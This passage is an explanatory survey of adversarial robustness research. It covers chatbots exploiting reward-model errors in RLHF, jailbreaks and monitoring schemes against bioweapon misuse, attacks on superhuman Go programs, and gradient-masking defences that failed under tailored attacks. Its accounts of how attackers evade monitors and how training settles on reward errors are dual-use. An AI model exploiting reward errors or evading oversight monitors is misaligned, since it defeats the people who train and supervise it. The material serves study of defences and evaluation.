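Chatbot training provides the standard example. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a chatbot's answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. The score for an answer x is the rating people would really give, r(x), plus an error e(x):

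$$\hat r(x) = r(x) + e(x)$$

Training raises the sum, and a larger error raises it just as well as a better answer does.

Suppose a chatbot can give 10,000 different answers to a question, and people would rate each one from 0 to 10. The reward model matches their ratings on every answer except a worthless one, which deserves 0 but gets 12. If the chatbot initially gives that answer once in 10,000 times, the reward model's average error is 0.0012 points, and a test on a few hundred ordinary answers would almost certainly miss the mistake. But a training process that searches for the highest score will settle on that answer.

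The danger depends on what the helper does. FAR.AI rated several approaches, and calls the ratings subjective:

| Use of the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model, as in RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight: AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning: the main system copies examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
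| Imitative amplification: a model trained to imitate people consults copies of itself, and a new model learns from the results | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tool: the helper tests or inspects the main system but does not train it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

An auditing tool is safer because the main system gets no reward for fooling it. If developers use the tool's results to decide which training runs to abandon, however, they still create some pressure toward systems that fool it. Training the system to imitate humans removes most of this pressure but limits the system to roughly human performance.

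The obvious objection is that RLHF works. The reward model only has to be right about the answers the chatbot currently gives. If training leads the chatbot to give a worthless answer that the reward model scores highly, people mark it down and developers retrain the reward model. On this view, poor robustness does little harm beyond requiring extra human labels, and larger models seem to need fewer of them. Companies also have a strong reason to notice worthless answers, because they make the chatbot a bad product. Some newer methods drop the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons.

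Developers also commonly penalise the chatbot for drifting from its earlier behaviour. Let π₀(x) be the probability of answer x before RLHF and β the strength of the penalty. The chatbot that best trades score against drift gives each answer with probability

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{\hat r(x)/\beta}$$

In the example, suppose the best honest answer scores 10 and the chatbot initially gives it once in 100 times. After training, the worthless answer is 0.01 × e^(2/β) times as likely as the best one. With β = 1 this ratio is 0.07, so the penalty has suppressed the error. With β = 0.2 it is about 220, so the chatbot gives the worthless answer far more often than the best one. But a strong penalty equally suppresses excellent answers that the original chatbot rarely gave, so it works best when the chatbot has little to learn.

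*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* concedes that fresh human feedback helps, but warns that the main system may find the reward model's errors faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool the people too. Whether people can keep up depends a lot on how far each correction generalises. Marking down one worthless answer might teach the reward model to reject a thousand like it, or only that one.

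The objection looks strong for present chatbots on tasks where people can tell a good answer from a bad one. It is much weaker when people cannot check the work, because the correction then has to come from another helper model, which makes errors of its own. FAR.AI considers robustness a crowded field with modest results. Rather than have everyone work on it, FAR.AI would like to see alignment methods that still work when the helper models are vulnerable.

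### Blocking dangerous requests

The misuse argument begins with a model that could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The developer keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds classifiers that screen the questions and answers. These safeguards are learned models too, and people can find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past them. The users who would do the most damage are also likely to try the hardest, so a safeguard that stops nearly everyone else may fail against them. If one forbidden answer can contribute to a catastrophe, average performance is the wrong measure. The argument applies only to models with private weights, since anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing.

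Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* accepts that jailbreaks work and that robustness research has been slow, but argues that developers don't need robust models. It assumes that would-be bioterrorists are small groups without top expertise, who would need the equivalent of many hours of advice. They would therefore have to send hundreds or perhaps thousands of queries, and the developer would need to catch only one of these.

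The proposal is to remove biology from the main model's training data and sell access to a separate biology model, at a higher price, to customers who have shown a passport or similar proof of identity. Several monitoring models check the traffic. Some are given only the question, some only the answer, and some a paraphrase. People then read the most suspicious exchanges. Anyone they catch seeking help with a weapon or trying to jailbreak the model loses access permanently, and suspected bioterrorists are also referred to the FBI.

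Suppose that human reviewers can read 0.1% of all queries, and that with this limit the monitors flag a skilled attacker's dangerous query only 5% of the time. If the attacker needs n queries and each has the same independent chance of detection, the chance of catching the attacker is

$$1-(1-0.05)^n$$

If monitors miss 19 out of 20 dangerous queries, and each query is caught or missed independently, they still have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one in 100. That chance falls to 79% for 30 queries and 40% for 10. Redwood Research mentions that a model might help an attacker through a handful of very good answers. It thinks this probably wouldn't help much with bioweapons, but acknowledges that the whole disagreement may depend on this point. A system that can carry out a long project from a single instruction would also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs.

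Independence is the more fragile assumption, because an attacker who finds a phrasing that fools the monitors once can use it again. Suppose that one attacker in five has such a trick and is never flagged, while the other four each face a 6.25% chance of being flagged per query. The average is still 5%, but the chance of catching an attacker over 100 queries drops from 99.4% to about 80%. The monitors therefore need to be robust too. Redwood Research acknowledges that the plan fails if a user can consistently jailbreak the monitors along with the model. It hopes that bans will stop attackers before they find such a trick by experimenting. Attackers could still practise on a copy built from public models, so the proposal has expert testers try this. The plan passes only if making about 50 varied bioterror queries gives the testers a very high chance of being detected.

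The risk also grows with the number of attackers. If 200 independent attackers each have a 0.6% chance of escape, the chance that at least one escapes is about 70%. Redwood Research proposes shutting down the service or spending more on monitoring once more than three FBI investigations are open.

Cybercrime leaves more room for error in one way, because a developer trying to keep the damage below $100 million might tolerate up to 100,000 criminal queries. However, developers cannot restrict code writing to a special service for users with verified identities, and bans are less effective without identity checks.

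The objection refutes the claim that a model must refuse every dangerous request. Limits and bans can turn a weak detector into a strong safeguard if the harm takes many queries and the same evasion doesn't work on all of them. Someone still has to attack the complete system to establish that both conditions hold.

### An attacker as a measure of the worst case

*Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Carlini, gives alignment researchers a reason to think about attackers even if they expect none. He considers a model that might happen to discover how to deceive its user. If an adversary who tries to cause this cannot, he argues, it won't happen by chance either, because the adversary could have caused any failure that could occur by chance.

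The step is valid only if the adversary would have found the failure. In the same talk, Carlini demonstrated an attack that missed failures because it ran in the wrong direction. He took a defended CIFAR-10 classifier from a leading security conference, with 92% clean accuracy, and ran the attack that came with it. Accuracy rose to 100% on the pictures he used. An attack should lower accuracy, so he changed one character to reverse its direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

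A short calculation shows how much the strength of the search matters. Let h be the probability, before any test, that a model has a serious error within the attacker's reach, and let s be the probability that the attack finds such an error if there is one. After an attack fails,

$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{attack failed})=\frac{h(1-s)}{h(1-s)+(1-h)}$$

If we start 90% sure that an error exists, a failed attack lowers that to about 8% when s = 0.99, but only to 89% when s = 0.1.

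Gradients make strong searches for attacks on image classifiers possible, and Carlini says he can tell within two days whether a defence works. He doubts that anyone can do this for a language model. Text comes in discrete pieces, so an attacker can't change a word slightly and follow the gradient. Attackers also have no formula for whether an answer explains how to build a bomb, so they use a stand-in, such as the probability that the answer opens by agreeing to help. Failing on the stand-in doesn't rule out that another way of asking would work. Carlini grants that text may be easier to defend than images because there are fewer possible inputs, but he worries that we wouldn't know if someone had succeeded. Failed attacks are therefore weaker evidence of robustness for language models, the systems his audience most wanted to assess, than for image classifiers.

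Random behavior is unlikely to find a reward model's errors, but a system in training does not behave at random. If exploiting those errors increases reward, training may search for them far longer than any team of testers did, so the testers' failure to find them offers little reassurance that training won't.

A successful attack can make an error seem more likely in ordinary use than it is. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. It had been public since 2019, and many amateurs and professionals had practised against it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) exposed flaws in KataGo that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had exploited before. Those flaws had done little harm while nobody was looking for them.

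### Superhuman Go programs can still lose badly

Go is a good place to test whether robustness comes with capability. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. An attacker playing against a Go program can make only legal moves. KataGo, a program that learned by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. It searches possible continuations before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. In recent versions, about 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

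Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones with more search. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its moves, but had no access to the weights. It learned only from its own moves, so it was not trained to imitate its opponent.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. When the researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could not change the result, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

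Repeating the attack against the repaired program produced a different strategy. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture. Without search, the repaired program lost all 1,048 games. The original program lost 97.3% of games at 4,096 search visits per move and 72% of 50 games at 10 million, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

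Human amateurs beat the adversary, so it was exploiting a weakness in one opponent rather than playing Go well in general. An expert on the research team studied its games and, unaided, used the same strategy to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose.

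KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring trick was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One used nine rounds of training, in which a defender trained against the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against that defender. The other tested whether KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, had caused the vulnerability. It replaced that network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

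| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move for the defender | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Offers a "gift" exchange of stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
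| Nine rounds of training | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates the transformer program just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. The program still played at the level of top humans, and the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The convolutional design therefore does not explain the blind spot. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that only plays against itself may never have to learn how to handle such positions.

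The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the nine-round experiment needed less than 5% of the defender's computing power to win 81% of games at 512 visits, but its progress stalled when the defender searched more. More search also helped KataGo's own patched version. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% as visits rose to 65,536. A newer attacker then won 56% of games at that number of visits against a version with more adversarial training, so the 27% was probably partly due to a weak attacker.

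The nine-round experiment is a clearer case of this. Three of the intermediate defenders lost relatively few games to the attackers trained against them, so someone who stopped there might have called them robust. But the last attacker beat all three, and the researchers concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

All this is good evidence that superhuman average play does not by itself produce robustness, but weaker evidence that robustness is out of reach. Rings vary in size, position and contents in enormously many ways, so successive ring attacks may all exploit one gap that training has only partly filled. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough variety of attacks might close the gap, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders against them.

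### Do larger language models resist attack better?

Go programs are narrow, and perhaps more general systems will become more robust as they grow. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with about 8 million to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Most of the tasks were yes-or-no classifications, such as whether an email is spam, which make it clear whether an attack worked. The attacker could add a short string to the end of the text. The researchers counted only examples that a model had classified correctly before the attack, so that they didn't mistake its ordinary errors for successful attacks.

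Size alone made models more robust on some tasks but not on others. The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist replacements for single tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps the replacement that works best. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. On a task of comparing the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack, but they had received safety training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

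Adversarial training improved robustness much more than increasing model size did. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power to reach the same level. They were also more robust than smaller models when the attacker put the adversarial string near the end of the text instead of at the very end. The robustness gained from training did not reliably transfer to attacks with the string at the beginning, regardless of model size.

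Howe and colleagues then measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender uses more compute on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the relation was roughly a straight line with a slope below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. For a model of a given size, attackers therefore gain when both sides double their compute. But the line shifted in the defender's favour for larger models, and if that trend continues, attacking could eventually take more compute than defending.

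The conclusion depends heavily on that "if". The models were small by current standards, and the extrapolation goes well beyond their size. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on early results from this work, Gleave (2024) said that defenders had to spend orders of magnitude more than attackers. He added that bigger models are harder to exploit but also more worth exploiting, which could leave the balance unchanged. However, a company training a leading model has far more computing power than most attackers, and it can add other defences.

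A model can also spend more computing power on each answer. Howe and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zaremba and colleagues suggesting that this reliably improves robustness. This fits the Go results, where extra search nearly always lowered the attacker's win rate, but KataGo's results at 10 million visits suggest that the benefit is limited.

More recent work trains an attacking language model and a defending one together, much like the nine rounds in Go. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports better resistance than its comparison methods. GCG still succeeded in 24.4% of cases, compared with 9.1% and 12.8% for two attacks that write readable prompts, the kind the defence mainly targets. In *GPT-Red* (2026), the defender's resistance to prompt injection rose almost steadily on tests outside its training. Each time the attacker found a trick, the defender learned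 to resist it and the attacker moved on to another. This is the most encouraging trend of its kind, but it measures the effect of sustained adversarial training, so it doesn't show that robustness comes with capability.

Attackers in *GPT-Red* also often settled on a narrow class of tricks, as some had in Go. Training them against several defenders at once made their attacks more varied. In Go, three weak defenders looked strong because the attackers had got stuck, so a rising score in this kind of training is trustworthy only to the extent that the attacks are varied.

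## Why have so many published defences failed?

In the Go experiments, three defenders looked robust because their attackers had got stuck during training. Image classifiers have also looked robust many times when they were not. Researchers usually report a defence's accuracy under PGD or a similar attack, and gradient masking can make that figure far too high, because the gradient no longer leads the attack to adversarial examples that other search methods can still find.

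### How rounding stops PGD

A defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image enters the network, to try to remove small changes. If an attacker raises a value from 117 to 119, both the original and the altered value round to 112.

By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD follows is the slope of the loss with respect to the rounded value, multiplied by the slope of the rounding step. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, because a value slightly above or below 117 still rounds to 112. The output changes only at halfway points such as 120, where it jumps. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the picture stays at its random starting point however many steps PGD takes. The measured robust accuracy is then the accuracy under slight random noise, which is usually close to clean accuracy.

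The pictures are no safer than before. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can raise 117 to 121, which rounds to 128, so a change of 4 has become a change of 16. In the linear cat-and-dog classifier from the first section, with 3,072 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, the attacker could shift the score by 0.96. With rounding, each value can reach a neighbouring level in only one direction, and for about half the values this is the direction the attacker wants. The possible shift is about

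$$1536 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{16}{255} \approx 0.96,$$

exactly what it was without the defence.

To find that shift, the attacker computes the gradient as if rounding did nothing. The attack still runs each picture through the real defence to get its label and loss. Only in the backward calculation does it replace the slope of zero with 1, the slope of the identity function. If g is the rounding step and f the network,

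$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_u f(u)\,\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

In the linear example, this gradient is the list of weights, so PGD moves every value by 8 in the direction that lowers the score. About half the values cross a halfway point. The score of a cat picture drops from 0.5 to about −0.46, and the classifier labels it "dog".

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The stand-in can be any smooth function close to the step it replaces, and the attacker usually needs only some extra iterations to make up for its errors. Keeping the real step on the forward pass often matters. When the researchers used the stand-in for both passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

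### Three ways to lose the gradient, and the remedies

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and found that seven relied on gradient masking. The researchers call the masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from a defence's design, whether or not the designers intended it, and they distinguish three forms.

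Rounding is the simplest example of *shattered* gradients, where some step has no slope or numerical errors give it a wrong one. Thermometer encoding, a more elaborate example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, and 80% when they added adversarial training. BPDA, using a smooth ramp in place of each jump, cut these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone keeps nearly 50%, so adding the encoding had made it less effective. The encoding had weakened the attack used to generate the training examples, which left the network vulnerable to a stronger one.

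*Stochastic* gradients arise when a defence makes random choices each time it classifies a picture. A gradient computed for one set of choices may point the wrong way for the next. The attacker can compute it many times with fresh choices and follow the average, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT). It works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

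Here t is one random transformation of the picture. If the true gradient for some pixel is 1 and the random choice of t adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5, a single calculation gives the correct sign 58% of the time. Averaging ten calculations raises this to 74%, and averaging a hundred raises it to 98%.

One of the nine defences randomly resized each ImageNet picture and padded it with a border of random width, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its designers tested it with an attack that used a small fixed set of these combinations, and the defence kept 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack using many more as computationally impossible. EOT needs only a sample of the combinations at each step, and it reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on a picture as successful only if the defence misclassified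 it ten times out of ten.

*Vanishing or exploding* gradients come from long calculations in which each result feeds the next, because the slope of the whole is the product of the slopes of the steps. Over 200 steps, the product is below one billionth if each slope is 0.9, and about 190 million if each is 1.1. Defences that try to repair a picture before classifying it often rely on long calculations of this kind.

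Defense-GAN, for example, uses a generator G, a network that draws realistic digits from a short list of numbers z. To classify a picture x, the defence searches for the drawing G(z) closest to x and classifies that drawing instead. An attacker can get around this by searching over z, rather than over pixels, for a drawing that resembles x but that the classifier gets wrong. If the defence's search were perfect, it would return such a drawing unchanged, so the attacker never has to compute a gradient through it. The attacker's search always succeeded, with changes less than one and a half times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

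However, the real repair step often failed to find a drawing's own z and replaced the drawing with a different one, which undid the attack. The researchers then used BPDA, which succeeded only 45% of the time. Defense-GAN's remaining protection came from this flaw in its search rather than from the principle behind it.

In the full results below, MNIST is a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Where designers had combined their method with adversarial training, the figure is for the method alone.

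| Design | Masking | Data | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Cropping, compressing or reassembling the picture | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Detector that measures distances to neighbouring pictures | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Switching off random units in the network | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
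| PixelDefend, which repairs pictures with a generative model | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, half the usual budget | 15% |

The first six defences failed completely, since their accuracy under attack was no better than the 10% expected from guessing among the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Defense-GAN failed partially. The two defences that held up both use adversarial training, though one of these had a reported accuracy of only 16%. Mądry and colleagues' network held up because they had already attacked it properly themselves.

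### Attackers who ignore the defence

Many defences failed for a simpler reason, which is that nobody had tested them against attacks designed to defeat them. By 2017 several groups had given up on classifying altered pictures correctly and were trying to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers of this kind. They considered an attacker who does not know that the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its design but not its trained weights.

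One detector gave the digit classifier an eleventh class for altered pictures. It caught 98.5% of examples from an attacker unaware of the detector. An attacker who knows about it can attack the new network directly, searching for a picture that the network assigns to a wrong digit and therefore not to the eleventh class. This worked every time, and the average change to the picture grew only from 2.05 to 2.26 in the ℓ2 norm. An attacker without the weights could train a copy on separate data and attack that, and 98% of the resulting examples also fooled the original detector.

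When the detector was a separate network, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into one function, with an extra score that exceeded all the others whenever the detector flagged an input. They then attacked this function as if it were an ordinary classifier, and again succeeded every time.

Some detectors relied on a quirk of the data. Hendrycks and Gimpel used principal component analysis, which rewrites each picture as a sum of fixed patterns, ordered from most to least variable across the dataset. Altered MNIST digits made far more use of the last patterns than natural ones did. Those patterns mostly describe the border around the digit, which is almost always black, and the attack had changed the border pixels slightly. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference disappeared. Another detector scored how typical a picture was of its class, and on CIFAR-10 it rated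 80% of the adversarial examples as more typical than the originals.

Five of the ten detectors gave no added robustness against the informed attacker. Three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six were much less effective than reported even against an attacker who didn't know about them, because their designers had tested them with weak attacks. A detector that used the network's inner layers caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

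The first attack tailored to a defence did not always work. One detector ran the classifier repeatedly with random units switched off and raised an alarm if the answers disagreed. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples produced by the obvious tailored attack. That attack's loss function combined quantities that varied on very different scales, and gradient descent could not balance them. An attack with a better loss function defeated the detector. Researchers who had stopped at the obvious attack could have reported, in good faith, that their detector withstood an attacker who knew all about it.

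### One defence, four versions

The problem continued despite better attacks and published advice. SABRE, the defence that Carlini broke in his talk by changing one character, had appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. It filters each input to remove adversarial noise before a network classifies it. Its designers said it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%.

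*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes four breaks, the last of which was the minus sign. The designers released new code after each of the first three.

| Version of SABRE | Why the designers' attack failed | Carlini's change | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original code | BPDA replaced a usable gradient with a crude estimate | Remove BPDA | 0% |
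| First revision | A supposedly smooth rounding step had a slope pointing backwards | Add BPDA | 0% |
| Second revision | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Leave the rounding out during the attack | 0% |
| Third revision | Unexplained: PGD raised accuracy to 100% | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% |

SABRE's second revision is a real case of the rounding example from the start of this section. The rounding stopped PGD from making progress, so SABRE appeared to keep 90% robust accuracy. Carlini ignored the rounding throughout the attack and restored it for the final test, where robust accuracy fell to zero. This shortcut worked with only eight levels, though it had failed against two of the ICLR defences. BPDA was the fault in the original code but the fix in the first revision, so evaluators can't include it by default. For the first revision, Carlini had to train the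 CIFAR-10 model himself because the designers had not yet supplied one.

The published figures already gave reason to doubt the defence. SABRE's designers reported about 93% accuracy at an attack budget of 0.5, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. With that budget, an attacker can turn every picture into the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. On a set of spoken commands, SABRE's accuracy rose from 83.6% without an attack to 95.7% under 20 steps of PGD.

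The designers replied that SABRE filters more strongly when it detects more noise, so attacked inputs can come out cleaner than untouched ones. They accepted the argument about grey pictures in theory, but said it does not guarantee that any given attack will find such a change. They had used "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and had left attacks designed against SABRE for future work. They also considered attacks without gradients outside their threat model, but Carlini answered that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it.

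The reply about grey pictures is almost a concession, since it leaves open the possibility that the attacks missed changes that exist. SABRE's designers had also compared it with ME-Net, a similar defence that Tramèr and colleagues had broken in 2020, two months after its publication. They knew ME-Net had been broken but did not try a similar attack on SABRE.

The same conference had accepted another broken defence, AI-Guardian, the year before. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, found that it gave no more robustness than having no defence. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code from his instructions.

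### Ensemble everything everywhere

SABRE's tables should have made reviewers suspicious. In August 2024, two Google DeepMind researchers released a defence with much better evidence behind it. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) started from the idea that people never see a single frozen image. Our eyes constantly make small movements, and the same object appears at many sizes and degrees of blur.

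The defence has three parts:

1. It copies the picture at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side and adds random noise, shifts and colour changes. It then stacks the enlarged copies into one input with twelve colour channels instead of three.
2. It reads a prediction from many layers of the network. When an attack makes a dog look like a car to the last layer, most earlier layers still register a dog.
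3. It combines these predictions with a rule the designers call CrossMax. The rule lowers each layer's scores so that the layer's top score is zero, then lowers each class's scores so that the class's top score across the layers is zero. The final score for a class is the third highest that remains.

If the layers' predictions are simply averaged, one badly fooled layer can override the others. CrossMax combines the predictions in a way that prevents this.

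The designers reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 and without adversarial training. The best models on the RobustBench leaderboard scored 73.7% and 42.7%. Light adversarial training raised the new defence's scores to 78% and 51%. The CIFAR-10 figures came from only 128 images, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 8 points around 72%, so the exact ranking meant little. But sampling error alone couldn't give a broken defence a score of 72%.

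The designers had used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences, and the results were high but not absurd. They had also removed parts of CrossMax one at a time and concluded that it was very unlikely to be masking gradients. The strongest evidence was that when they started from a blank image and followed the gradient towards a class, recognisable features of that class appeared, whereas most networks would have produced something like static. This suggested that the gradients carried real information and that the network relied on features people also use. Earlier researchers had seen such interpretable gradients in robust models.

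Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, showed that a model can have interpretable gradients and almost no robustness. Following the gradient for many steps may turn an image into a recognisable cat, even when the gradient is useless for finding a small adversarial change to the original image.

Researchers trained one defence with its designers' public code and plotted the loss around a picture. The surface was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the random choices constant. They also altered the network's last layer so that every input had an adversarial example within the allowed distance. The original evaluation found one for only 60% of inputs on this altered network, so its results cannot support a claim that the defended network has few adversarial examples.

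CrossMax was the main obstacle to an attack. It bases a class's final score on whichever layer ranks third, and that layer keeps changing as the attacker alters the image. This makes the score harder to attack by gradient descent, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan had presented as a strength, but an attacker can get around it by using a simpler model. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that easier model, and tested the resulting images on the real one. Each step in the table below builds on the previous one. All rows but the last come from the first version of the critique, which tested 100 images.

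| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Build the examples on the version with a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over the random choices (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Finish with a few steps on the full defence | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| Repeat the finishing stage | 3.5% | 0.3% |
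| Final result in the revised critique | 11% | 14% |

Plain PGD with many steps already did better than AutoAttack. Nothing in the list was new in 2024, and according to the critique, another group had found a similar attack at about the same time.

The revision was necessary because the critics' own code contained an error, which Fort (2025) describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Each time the code repeated the attack, it measured the budget from the previous round's altered picture instead of from the original. A pixel value of 120 could rise to 128 in the first round, 136 in the second and 144 in the third. Over 20 rounds the change could reach 160/255, which is twenty times the budget and easily visible. Fort found the error in December 2024, before the NeurIPS conference. Zhang confirmed it by email, and Florian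 Tramèr, the senior author, apologised publicly two days later.

Fort argues that the defence keeps meaningful robustness when attacks stay within bounds. He attacked a stronger version, which combined all 54 layers of a large network, and measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. He also objects that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture in Lausanne, he showed two attacked pictures with a short list of possible labels. The audience mostly chose the same labels as the model, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain.

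If permitted changes can alter a picture's true label, the usual definition of robust accuracy penalises a model for agreeing with people. This is most likely to happen with pictures of 32 × 32 pixels in a hundred similar classes. But two chosen pictures and a short list of answers aren't enough to establish how often it happens, and it would have to happen very often to explain a fall from 48% to 14%.

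The two sides are closer on the main question than their exchange suggests. By either account, the original figures were much too high. Fort's result of just over 20%, for a stronger model than the critics had, is less than half of what he and Lakshminarayanan first reported and about half of the leaderboard's best score at the time. The error in the critique still mattered, because 14% on CIFAR-100 is well above the 1% expected from guessing, whereas the critique's first version had found no robustness.

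### Did the critics choose weak targets?

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini himself raises the objection that a critic can always find bad papers to break, and that a field should be judged by its best work. This objection weakens the evidence from the two IEEE symposium cases. He saw warning signs in both papers, so they show that peer review can miss a worthless defence, but we can't use them to estimate how often typical defences are worthless.

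The two older studies are harder to dismiss because their authors chose targets by a rule. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers on detection to appear. Athalye and colleagues took every paper accepted at one conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and they reported the two that survived. They made one exception to their rule by including the distance-based detector, whose designers had told them it was not meant as a defence. Without it, six of eight failed. If the nine papers were a random sample, the true failure rate could lie anywhere from about 40% to 97%, because the sample is so small.

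"Ensemble everything everywhere" also seemed a strong defence, since it claimed to beat the leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues go further, saying that all empirical defences have eventually been broken except those based on adversarial training. Their claim can only cover defences that somebody has attacked. Most of the thousands of papers on the subject have not been tested in this way, and a critic who fails to break a defence has less to publish than one who succeeds.

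Reviewers also select, and Carlini notes that they find a claim of near-perfect robustness more tempting than a small improvement. A faulty test can easily produce such a claim. Suppose that five of every hundred new defences really reach 60% robust accuracy. Suppose also that nine in ten of the other 95 are correctly found to be ineffective, but the rest appear to reach 60% because their designers' attack got stuck. A conference that accepts only papers reporting 60% or more will then publish about two false successes for every real one.

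## What must an evaluation do before its result can be believed?

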